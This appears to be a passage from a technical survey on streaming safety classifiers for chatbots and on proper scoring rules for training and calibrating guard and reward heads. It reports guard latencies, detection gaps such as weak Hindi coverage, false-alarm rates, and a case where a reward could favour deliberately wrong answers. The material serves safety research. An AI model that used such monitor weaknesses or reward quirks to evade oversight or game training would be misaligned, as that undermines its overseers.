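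On one Nvidia H100 GPU, the guard takes 23.7 ms to score one new token in each of 64 simultaneous answers. That averages 0.37 ms of GPU time per token, but each token still waits the full 23.7 ms for its score. If the chatbot writes more than about 42 tokens per second to each user, the guard can't keep up. Scoring one token in a single answer takes nearly as long, 22.2 ms, because most of the time goes into launching operations on the GPU. The scoring time barely changes as the answer grows, because 18 of the model's 24 layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of storing every earlier token.

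A second version covers 17 languages. Its main training set has labels only for whole answers, so every token of a harmful answer in that set counts as unsafe, as in Constitutional Classifiers. After a corrective phase, it reaches an average F1 of 83.1, but only 64.2 in Hindi, where it misses 22.2% of the harmful answers.

### Heads on the generator's own hidden states

A separate guard has to process text that the chatbot has already processed. An alternative is to attach the safety head to the chatbot and use the hidden states it computes anyway. Anthropic's later classifiers include linear scoring heads of this kind, called linear probes. A probe on one layer adds only a few thousand multiplications per token.

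*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, describes a larger head for the same purpose. The chatbot's weights stay frozen, so its answers don't change. At each token, PGuard takes hidden states from several layers and mixes them with weights that depend on the token:

x_t = Σ g_{t,i} h_t^{(i)}

where the weights g_{t,i} come from a softmax over the layers. The simplest version classifies each x_t separately. Two others also keep a running memory of earlier tokens, either as moving averages or in a small recurrent network called a GRU. The training labels apply to segments of an answer, and the loss counts only at selected positions near the end of each segment.

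The memory raised average F1 on eight benchmarks for answers. With Qwen3-8B as the chatbot, F1 rose from 0.815 without memory to 0.845 with the GRU and 0.858 with moving averages. With Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 0.795 to 0.860 and 0.833, respectively. The memory probably helps because the frozen layers were trained to predict text, not to carry evidence of harm forward to later positions. HaloGuard 2.0 can work without such a memory because fine-tuning adapts its layers to the task. In the same comparison, Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B scored 0.830 and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B 0.866, so a head on the chatbot can match a separate guard of similar size.

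PGuard adds between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total time on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. That chatbot uses about 10 billion weights for each token, so a separate guard with eight billion weights would add roughly 80% to the arithmetic, and even one the size of HaloGuard 2.0 would add about 8%. PGuard updates its memory at every token but saves further time by calculating a score only at intervals, such as every tenth token.

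Wrongly stopped answers are a bigger concern. On ordinary conversations that the developers treat as harmless, the PGuard versions flagged 3.69% to 5.05% of prompts and 2.32% to 2.80% of answers. At these settings, an operator with a million harmless answers a day would stop at least 23,000 of them. The separate guards had broadly similar rates on answers, so the problem doesn't come from sharing hidden states. The PGuard versions also flagged 6.12% to 15.35% of harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous. Such rates may be acceptable if a flag only sends the conversation to a second, more careful guard, an arrangement PGuard also supports.

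The disadvantage is that the head depends on one particular chatbot. A developer who changes the chatbot's weights has to retrain or at least retest the head, and a company that uses a chatbot through another company's service usually can't see its hidden states. A guard that reads text works with any chatbot. Kavumba and colleagues could reuse StreamGuard's training labels for guards from other model families because they attach each label to a stretch of text rather than a token number.

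### Holding text back

Even a good streaming guard stops an answer only after the harmful text has begun, so users may already have seen what was written before the flag. For operators who can't accept this, Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer that holds text back until the guard has scored a little further ahead.

A buffer also lets the operator repair an answer. Alibaba combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with CARE, a method that goes back when the guard flags the text and has the chatbot try again, up to five times. With a 40-token buffer, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers to a set of harmful prompts that another Qwen model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. The judge also rated the answers' quality higher, so the gain in safety apparently didn't come from useless replies.

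*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses whole sentences as the buffer. While the chatbot writes one sentence, the guard checks the text up to the end of the previous one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. After the first sentence, this adds no waiting time as long as each check finishes before the chatbot finishes the next sentence.

SentGuard writes a structured verdict instead of using a scoring head. The verdict gives the kind of response, the level of risk, the categories of harm and a final label. Yu and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B with low-rank adapters on 62,000 complete and partial conversations. Many of the partial ones are cut off close to the first unsafe sentence. Training starts with complete answers, and a second stage adds the partial ones with four times the weight.

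Across five benchmarks, SentGuard detected 90.5% of the harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of the harmless ones. On WildGuardTest, it detected 83.5% within the first sentence, compared with 33.8% for Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, at similar false alarm rates (4.5% and 4.0%). Part of this difference may come from SentGuard's written verdicts or its training data, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that sentences are a better unit than tokens.

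A guard for complete answers can fail on partial ones. On StreamSafe, Yu and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen has an F1 of 95.3 on complete answers. When it checks the same kind of answer sentence by sentence, it flags 45.4% of the harmless ones at some point. WildGuard flags 45.2%, and Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream, which was trained on labels for partial answers, flags 12.6%.

The hidden state at a token can contain information from all the text before it. The main difficulty with token-level guards is therefore that a sentence may be incomplete when they score it, whereas Yu and colleagues attribute the guards' instability to single tokens carrying too little meaning. An operator could use a linear head and act on its score only at the end of each sentence, which would avoid mid-sentence decisions without the extra computation needed to write a verdict.

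## Which losses train the head, and when are they proper scoring rules?

A scoring head's output approximates a true probability only if the loss that trains it is a proper scoring rule. Log loss, the usual loss for yes/no labels, is proper, and so is squared error. The Bradley–Terry loss is proper for the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another, but it leaves the level of any single score undetermined. A Bradley–Terry loss with an added margin is not proper, and neither is a reward given only for being right. Both tend to produce overconfident probabilities.

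### What makes a loss proper

Let the label y be 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose that among all the texts a model can't tell apart, a share p is harmful, and that the model gives them the probability q. Its expected loss is

L(q) = p × loss(q, 1) + (1 − p) × loss(q, 0)

A loss is proper if q = p minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other value of q does. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery define the same property for a reward that the forecaster maximises, and they trace the idea back to at least 1952. Proper scoring rules became a standard way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

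Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is −log q when y is 1 and −log(1 − q) when y is 0. The slope of its expected value is

dL/dq = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

This is negative for every q below p and positive for every q above it, so the only minimum is at q = p.

The Brier score is the squared error (q − y)². Its expected value is

L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

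The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only at q = p. Both losses are therefore strictly proper.

Absolute error, |q − y|, is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value, p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, equals p + (1 − 2p)q, which is linear in q. If p is above one half, the expected loss falls as q increases, so the best report is 1. The table shows the expected losses for p = 0.7.

| Stated probability | Log loss | Brier score | Absolute error |
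|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Even a perfect model has a Brier score of 0.21 here, because the outcome is uncertain. A guard tested on borderline texts will therefore look worse than an equally good guard tested on obvious ones. Gneiting and Raftery warn about such comparisons for weather forecasts, where some places and seasons are harder to predict than others.

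There are infinitely many proper losses, which can be seen by plotting the lowest achievable expected loss against p. For the Brier score, this gives the arch p(1 − p). A model that always states 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.01p + 0.81(1 − p), which is a straight line that touches the arch at p = 0.9 and lies above it everywhere else. When p is 0.7, for instance, the line is at 0.25 and the arch is at 0.21. Gneiting and Raftery prove that every proper rule has this structure, apart from some technical conditions, and that the tangents of any concave curve define a proper rule.

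Proper losses differ in the size of the gradients they produce during training. If q = σ(z), where z is the logit from the head, and y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 otherwise), the gradient with respect to z is q − y for log loss and 2(q − y)q(1 − q) for the Brier score. For a text labeled harmful that the model rates at 0.01, the gradients are about −0.99 and −0.02. Log loss therefore changes the logit about 50 times as strongly in this case, which helps if the model is wrong but does harm if the label is wrong.

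Some developers add a squared-error term to log loss. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) do this to train a small model that routes court documents. They explain that log loss gives strong gradients on confident mistakes, while the bounded squared term keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. The sum of two proper losses is proper, so combining them has no downside in principle. In practice the choice of loss may not matter much, as Cobbe and colleagues found when they swapped one for the other in their maths verifier.

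Properness only determines where the expected loss is lowest. A head trained on too little data, or on top of layers that have lost the relevant information, can end up far from that minimum, so developers still have to measure whether the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

### Proper for which label?

Training a guard to write its verdict also trains a linear head with log loss. This loss is a proper scoring rule too, so expected loss is lowest when the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of p, the true probability of that label.

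But p is the probability of the label in the training data, which may not be the one the developer has in mind. Suppose each annotator would independently call a certain text unsafe with probability 0.7, and the developer keeps the majority vote of three. The label is then "unsafe" with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

so a perfectly trained guard will output 0.78. That number is correct for the majority vote and too high for a single annotator.

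Weighting the examples also moves the target. If harmful examples count k times as much as harmless ones, the best output is

q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 5, a text with a 10% risk gets a score of 0.36. Adding copies of harmful examples has the same effect. Doubling the number of safe examples lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.33, which fits the Qwen team's observation that a guard trained on more safe text becomes more permissive. HaloGuard 2.0's fivefold weight around the onset of harm pushes scores down just before the onset and up just after it. A developer may want this from an alarm, but it means the scores aren't plain probabilities.

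With outcome verifiers, it matters whether the loss applies to each token or to the whole answer. Lambert describes both versions. In one, every token has its own log loss against the final result, so each token's score is a proper estimate of the chance of success at that point. In the other, the model averages the logits of all T tokens first and applies a single log loss to

σ((z₁ + … + z_T) / T)

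The loss sets a proper target only for this average. Two tokens with logits of 5 and −3 give the same output, 0.73, as two tokens with logits of 1, so the loss doesn't determine the score at any one token. Lambert notes that developers nevertheless use such models to score single tokens. These scores may be useful, since the network has to compute them from the text, but the loss doesn't justify reading them as probabilities.

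### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model assigns each answer a positive strength and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with a probability equal to A's share of the two strengths. Writing the strengths as e^(r_A) and e^(r_B), so that the scores r can be any number, gives

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The loss is log loss on the yes/no question "did the judge prefer A?". If the judge chose A, the loss is −log σ(r_A − r_B). If the judge chose B, it is −log(1 − σ(r_A − r_B)), which equals −log σ(r_B − r_A). A single formula covers both cases:

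loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

For scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted preference is σ(1.5) = 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the judge prefers the first answer and 1.70 if the judge prefers the second.

Adding 10 to scores of 2.0 and 0.5 gives 12.0 and 10.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the prediction, the loss and the gradient don't change. Because log loss is strictly proper, training moves the predicted preference probability for each pair toward the correct one. But the loss doesn't measure whether either answer is good in absolute terms, so two terrible answers can both score 12.

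If judges prefer A with probability p, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(p/(1 − p)), or 0.85 for p = 0.7. If the preference is unanimous, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best. Most datasets contain only one judgement per pair, which makes every preference in them unanimous. A model that memorises its training pairs can therefore keep reducing the loss by widening the gaps, which makes its predictions overconfident. Training for one epoch limits this overconfidence.

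The formula also restricts which preferences a model can express. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. No set of scores reproduces this cycle. The model does best by giving all three answers the same score and predicting 0.5 for every pair, even though the loss is strictly proper. Now suppose judges only prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.7 each. In a model that matches both probabilities, the two score gaps of 0.85 add up to 1.69, so it has to predict 0.84 for A against C, regardless of how often judges actually prefer A to C.

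*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats an answer's quality as a probability distribution, not a single number, and derives the Bradley–Terry formula as a special case under specific assumptions about those distributions. Other assumptions would turn the same scores into different preference probabilities.

### Does a reward model need preference probabilities?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that the Bradley–Terry model isn't necessary, because a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. They contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard that uses the same formula. The leaderboard compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million contests, over 26,000 per model on average, which is enough data to estimate a separate strength for each one. In reward modelling,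 most answers appear in a single comparison, which is too little to estimate individual scores, and the model also has to score answers it has never seen. It can do so only because a network computes the score from features of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, such a network's estimates approach the true preference probabilities as the amount of data grows.

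But finding the best answer doesn't require those probabilities. Replacing every score r with h(r), where h is any increasing function, doesn't change the ranking or the top choice among 16 candidates. Sun and colleagues call the essential property order consistency. They assume that annotators make more mistakes the closer two answers are in quality, and show that a model that agrees with the annotators often enough must also rank most pairs correctly by true quality.

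Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method. The developer labels every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, trains an ordinary classifier on single answers, and uses its logit as the reward. The loss no longer has to take both answers in a pair together, and any off-the-shelf classifier will do. They tested the method in over 12,000 runs with six base models and two datasets and report that it works well.

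Log loss is a proper scoring rule for this classifier, but for a different event, that the answer won its comparison. The probability of winning depends on the opponents. A mediocre answer wins most of its comparisons if the other answers in the dataset are poor and loses most of them if the others are excellent. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the answer is as good as the average opponent.

The claim that ranking is enough holds for picking the best of several answers but is less convincing for reinforcement learning, where developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy is the original model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The size of the reward gap between two answers therefore affects the trained chatbot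 even when their ranking stays the same. For β = 1, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by 2.3, and a gap of 1.7 multiplies them by 5.5.

### Margins and ratings

Some losses ask for more than the right order. A margin version of the Bradley–Terry loss subtracts a fixed number m from the gap:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The model now has to put the chosen answer well ahead before the loss becomes small. To find the best gap Δ for a true preference p, set the slope of the expected loss to zero, which gives

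p / (1 − p) = (1 + e^(Δ−m)) / (1 + e^(−Δ−m))

When m = 0, the right-hand side is e^Δ, so the solution is Δ = log(p/(1 − p)). The gaps are wider when m = 1.

| True preference | Best gap, no margin | Best gap, margin 1 | Preference implied by the wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.43 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.10 | 0.96 |

The ranking doesn't change, but applying the sigmoid to the gap gives 0.81 when judges agree 70% of the time. If m is fixed and known, a developer can correct this by applying the formula above to the gap instead. This is much harder if m varies with how strongly each judge preferred the answer.

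A hinge loss, max(0, m − gap), discards more information. Song and colleagues use one to separate a guard's scores under two policies. If a developer applied it to preferences with m = 1, the expected loss would be lowest at a gap of 1 for every p between 0.5 and 1. The gap would therefore show which answer most judges prefer, but not how many of them prefer it.

When judges give ratings instead of choosing between answers, squared error is the obvious loss. For a score s and a rating y,

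expected (s − y)² = (s − mean rating)² + variance of the ratings

so the best score is the mean. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this one has an absolute meaning on the rating scale. It hides disagreement, though, since an answer that half the judges rate 1 and half rate 5 gets the same 3 as one that everybody finds average. Absolute error would instead recover the median. That also explains its failure with yes/no labels, because when 70% of the labels are 1, the median label is 1.

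To keep the disagreement visible, a head can return a probability for each rating level. Log loss is proper for such a distribution but ignores the order of the levels. If the true level is 3 out of 5 and the model gives it 0.8, the log loss is 0.22 whether the other 0.2 is on level 4 or on level 1. Antunes and colleagues therefore add the ranked probability score:

loss = Σ (F_k − C_k)²

Here F_k is the predicted probability that the level is k or lower, and C_k is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. In the example, the misplaced 0.2 adds 0.04 to the sum if it is on level 4 and 0.08 if it is on level 1. Each term is a Brier score for a yes/no question, so the sum is proper. Antunes and colleagues haven't yet established that the extra term helps, but they plan to test it.

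### Rewards for being right

Developers use reinforcement learning when they can't differentiate a loss directly, such as when a model reasons in text and then writes its confidence as a number.

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability q, and "yes" is right with probability p. Its expected reward is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which is exactly 1 minus the expected absolute error. For p = 0.7, the reward is 0.58 at q = 0.7, 0.66 at q = 0.9 and 0.70 at q = 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty whenever one answer is more likely than the other.

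A model that states its confidence separately has a related problem, because the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a known answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. With the right-or-wrong reward, the model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly. Its calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bins) and its Brier score were both 0.37, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same three results.

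The original model was also badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.53, so on this task the right-or-wrong reward reduced calibration error by raising accuracy from 39.7%. The evidence that this reward increases overconfidence comes from six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed (53.3% before and 53.9% after) but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Damani and colleagues add a Brier term to the reward and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and q is the stated confidence, then

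reward = c − (q − c)²

One might worry that the model would give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, which would make the Brier term perfect. A short calculation rules this out. For an answer that is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to report is q = p, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An honest answer with a 40% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.16, while a deliberately wrong one gets 0.

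Log loss doesn't work here, although it is strictly proper. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p, the probability that its answer is correct, minus the expected log loss. For p = 0.4, that is 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that bounded proper rules avoid this problem if the reward for correctness has enough weight.

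With RLCR, the calibration error fell to 0.03 on the training task and 0.21 on the other datasets, with accuracies of 62.1% and 56.2%. A separate classifier, trained with log loss to predict whether the right-or-wrong model's answers were correct, reached calibration errors of 0.07 and 0.24. Ordinary supervised training with a proper loss therefore achieved most of the improvement, but it required running a second large model. A linear head on the right-or-wrong model's last hidden state also had a low calibration error on the training task, 0.10, but it barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

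The trouble with log loss arises only when a model chooses the answer whose chances it then states. A verifier that rates somebody else's solutions has no such choice. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained one to reason about two solutions and rate each from 0 to 10, with log loss as the basis of the reward. To avoid infinite penalties, they first convert a rating v into a probability between 0.1 and 0.9:

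q = 0.1 + 0.08v

The rule is proper for q but not for v/10. If a solution is correct with probability 0.7, the best rating is 7.5, and any solution with at least a 90% chance of being correct should get a 10. A user who wants a probability has to convert v to q.

*ConfTuner* avoids reinforcement learning even though the model writes its confidence as a token. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the probability u_i that the model gives to each confidence token i, from 0 to N, and use the loss

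loss = Σ u_i (y − i/N)²

Here y is 1 if the model's answer was correct. The expected loss is lowest when all the probability is on the token closest to the true chance of success, such as "67" for two thirds. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore call the loss proper for stated confidence. This differs from the usual sense of proper because the token probabilities don't express the uncertainty. The stated confidence is also only as precise as the scale allows. With N = 1, the tokens are 0 and 1, the loss becomes absolute error, and a true chance of 0.7 leads to a stated confidence of 1.

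### A reward that follows the Brier gradient

A small change makes the right-or-wrong reward proper for a model that chooses among listed options. Let q_a be the model's probability for option a, and let c_a be 1 if a is correct and 0 otherwise. The model samples an option a and gets the reward c_a − q_a, so a correct answer gets little reward if the model was already sure of it, and the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the model's confidence in it.

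REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, changes the weights in the direction of the reward times ∇log q_a, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. Averaged over the options the model might sample, the update is

Σ q_a (c_a − q_a) ∇log q_a = Σ (c_a − q_a) ∇q_a = −½ ∇ Σ (q_a − c_a)²

The first step uses the identity q_a ∇log q_a = ∇q_a. The result is minus half the gradient of the Brier score, so on average the model moves towards a lower Brier score. Antunes and colleagues give this derivation and credit the observation to Anthony Maio, who used the reward in an open decision model.

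Suppose "yes" is right 70% of the time and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. The average reward for "yes" is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and for "no" it is 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2. Training therefore moves probability from "yes" to "no" until "yes" has a probability of 0.7. The plain right-or-wrong reward would average 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", so training would keep moving probability to "yes".

The identity holds only if the reward is treated as a constant during the update. If the developer also differentiated the q_a inside the reward, the update would maximise a different quantity, whose best value in this example is 0.6.

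Sampling also adds noise. In the example, the average update to the model's logit is −0.036, but single updates range from −0.81 to +0.09. Antunes and colleagues conclude that someone who knows the correct option should minimise the Brier score or log loss directly. Reinforcement learning is useful when only the result of the chosen action is visible. For instance, an office that sends a document to the wrong department learns that this department was wrong but not which one was right.

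In *this-that-model-1.0*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) train another decision model on a mixture of log loss and the Brier score. For examples where they observe only what happened after an action, they sample 32 options from the model's probabilities to get an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. It is unclear what the sampling gains, since they know the outcome and all the model's probabilities and could apparently calculate the score exactly.

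### Five proper rules compared

All strictly proper rules have the same ideal solution, but a model trained for a limited time on limited data may not reach it, and the choice of rule can affect the result. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* by training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to forecast news events. The model read articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned in text and wrote a probability. Its reward depended only on that probability and the eventual outcome.

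The five rules were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two members of the beta family. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²). For the beta family, the slope of the expected reward is

(p − q) × w(q)

where w is a positive weight function. The slope is zero only at q = p, whatever the weights, so every such rule is strictly proper. The log score corresponds to w = 1/(q(1 − q)) and the Brier score to a constant. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most of it near 0.5.

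Turtel and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, to keep each rule's original scale. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model writes one forecast of 0.05 and one of 0.15. The lower forecast has the better Brier score by 0.02 if the event doesn't happen, and the higher one is better by 0.18 if it does. Weighted by their probabilities, these differences cancel (0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1 × 0.18), as they should when both forecasts are equally far from the true probability. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences the same size. The lower forecast is then favored nine times out of ten, and training drives the forecasts towards zero. Standard GRPO can therefore produce overconfidence even when the original reward is a proper scoring rule.

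Garg and colleagues say they avoided squared error because it often pushes ratings to the extremes. The expected value of squared error wouldn't cause that, but the division in standard GRPO could. However, the division would also affect log loss, so it doesn't explain why they had more success with log loss.

Turtel and colleagues trained on 7,076 questions for 200 steps and tested on 965 others, with five forecasts per question. Lower numbers in the table are better, except in the last column, which gives the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

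| Training reward | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | Ranking (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would get a Brier score of 0.204. All five rules improved on the untrained model, four of them by clearly more than chance. Beta(8,8) did worst, possibly because it gives so little weight to low forecasts. Its weight at 0.05 is about a hundred-thousandth of its weight at 0.5, so moving between 0.05 and 0.01 barely changes the model's score. Beta(8,8) is strictly proper, but it provides almost no training signal in this range,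 which is where forecasts should fall for the many news questions with unlikely outcomes.

The differences among the other four are small, and each row comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, the Brier-trained model's narrow lead in Brier score disappeared. The average Brier scores were 0.1651 for log training and 0.1662 for Brier training, and the AUCs were identical. Log training still had a lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), though its worst seed was no better than a typical Brier seed.

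A more stable contrast appeared when a statistical model divided forecast error into bias, noise and missing information. In all the comparisons, Brier training got more information out of the articles, while log training gave less noisy forecasts. If that holds up elsewhere, log loss would suit an operator who acts on single scores, and the Brier score would suit one who mainly ranks cases or averages several forecasts. The evidence so far comes from one base model and one type of question, and Turtel and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each rule. Average answer length also ranged from about 360 tokens with the spherical score to about 2,700 with Beta(8,8), so the amount of computation differed along with the reward.

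## Can the score be read as a probability and used with a threshold?

A safety classifier's score can be read as a probability only after someone has checked it against labelled texts like those it will classify in use. A single score from a reward model can't be read as a probability, but the difference between two scores sometimes can. Setting a threshold also requires deciding how much worse it is to miss a harmful text than to flag a harmless one.

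Even with a proper loss, the score gets close to the true probability only with enough training data and a flexible enough model, and only for texts similar to the training texts. Results with ConfTuner's Brier-type loss show both limits. When Li and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on one question-answering dataset, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 4 points on new questions from that dataset, but 13 to 20 points on three of four other datasets. With Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was 42 points even on the dataset used for training.

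### Measuring calibration

A guard is calibrated if 70% of the texts that it scores at 0.7 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. To check this, a developer sorts labelled texts into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of harmful texts. A reliability diagram plots the shares against the scores, and a calibrated guard's points lie on the diagonal. In this invented example, a guard has scored 1,000 texts:

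| Score | Texts | Harmful | Harmful share | Score after temperature scaling | Score after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 48 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 42 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.98 | 300 | 255 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.85 |

The guard is overconfident at both ends. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of texts:

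ECE = 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.125

The ECE depends on how the texts are binned. If the developer merges the two middle rows, their errors partly cancel and the ECE falls to 0.089. With a single bin it is only 0.009, because the average score (0.404) happens to be close to the overall share of harmful texts (0.395). Very small bins inflate the ECE. In a bin of ten texts with a true risk of 50%, the observed share is off by 12 points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated guard gets a positive ECE. Cheng and colleagues avoid bins for one group of test questions by using a simulated environment where they can calculate the true probability.

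Many guard studies bin texts by the guard's confidence in its verdict instead of by its score for "unsafe". A score of 0.2 then counts as 80% confidence in "safe". This can hide scores that are consistently too high or too low. Suppose a guard scores half the texts at 0.2 and half at 0.8, but the true risks are 0.1 and 0.7. Both halves fall in the 80% confidence bin. The verdicts are right 90% of the time in the first half and 70% in the second, which averages to 80%, so the ECE is zero even though every score is too high.

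ECE weights each bin by the number of texts in it. In ordinary traffic nearly all texts are harmless and score close to 0, so the lowest bin dominates the ECE and large errors among the few high scores barely affect it. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also reports two measures for reasoning-step scores that would be useful for guards: a version of ECE that weights all bins equally and a Brier score that counts only overestimates.

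### Repairing the scores

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T, which the developer chooses to minimise log loss on labelled texts kept out of training. In the example, the best T is about 2. A score of 0.98 has a logit of 3.89. Dividing that by 2 gives 1.95, which corresponds to a score of 0.875. The ECE falls from 0.125 to 0.047. The ranking of the texts and all verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same.

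Temperature scaling can only pull all scores towards 0.5 or push them away from it, so it can't correct a guard whose scores are all too high. Platt scaling, σ(az + b), can correct this because it adds a shift b to the logit z.

Isotonic regression replaces the scores with the non-decreasing sequence of values that has the lowest squared error. In the example, the texts at 0.70 are harmful less often than those at 0.30, so the method pools the two groups and gives both 90/200 = 0.45. The ECE drops to zero, but only on the texts used to fit the regression. With few labelled texts, isotonic regression fits their noise, while temperature scaling is hard to overfit because it has only one parameter.

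### Calibrated but useless

A guard that scores every text in the example 0.395 has an ECE of zero, because 39.5% of the texts are harmful, but its scores don't separate harmful texts from harmless ones. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned measures can reward a model for giving every input the average score.

The Brier score exposes the difference. If s is the harmful share among texts with score q, it splits into

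Brier = average of (q − s)² + average of s(1 − s)

The first term measures miscalibration. The second falls only when the guard gets better at separating harmful from harmless texts, an ability called discrimination. The example guard gets 0.019 + 0.133 = 0.152, and the constant guard gets 0 + 0.239 = 0.239. The example guard is better despite its miscalibration, most of which a developer can repair afterwards, whereas recalibration cannot give the constant guard any discrimination.

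The benefit of passing a guard's least confident verdicts to another reviewer comes from discrimination rather than calibration. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes ResponseGuard, which scores text and images in one pass. If it passes on the least confident half of its verdicts, the error rate on the rest falls from 17.2% to 5.5%. The paper attributes this to calibrated scores, but the gain depends only on the order of the scores, because changing the temperature would leave the same half least confident.

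### How well calibrated are guards?

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 datasets and measured their expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for answers (MD-Judge). Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. ECE also varied widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful.

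Temperature scaling, the usual fix, helped little. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to all the other datasets. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It divides the guard's probabilities by those it gives to a blank input, to remove any built-in preference for one verdict. The table gives average ECE in per cent.

| Guard | Prompts, original | Prompts, temperature | Prompts, contextual | Answers, original | Answers, temperature | Answers, contextual |
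|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
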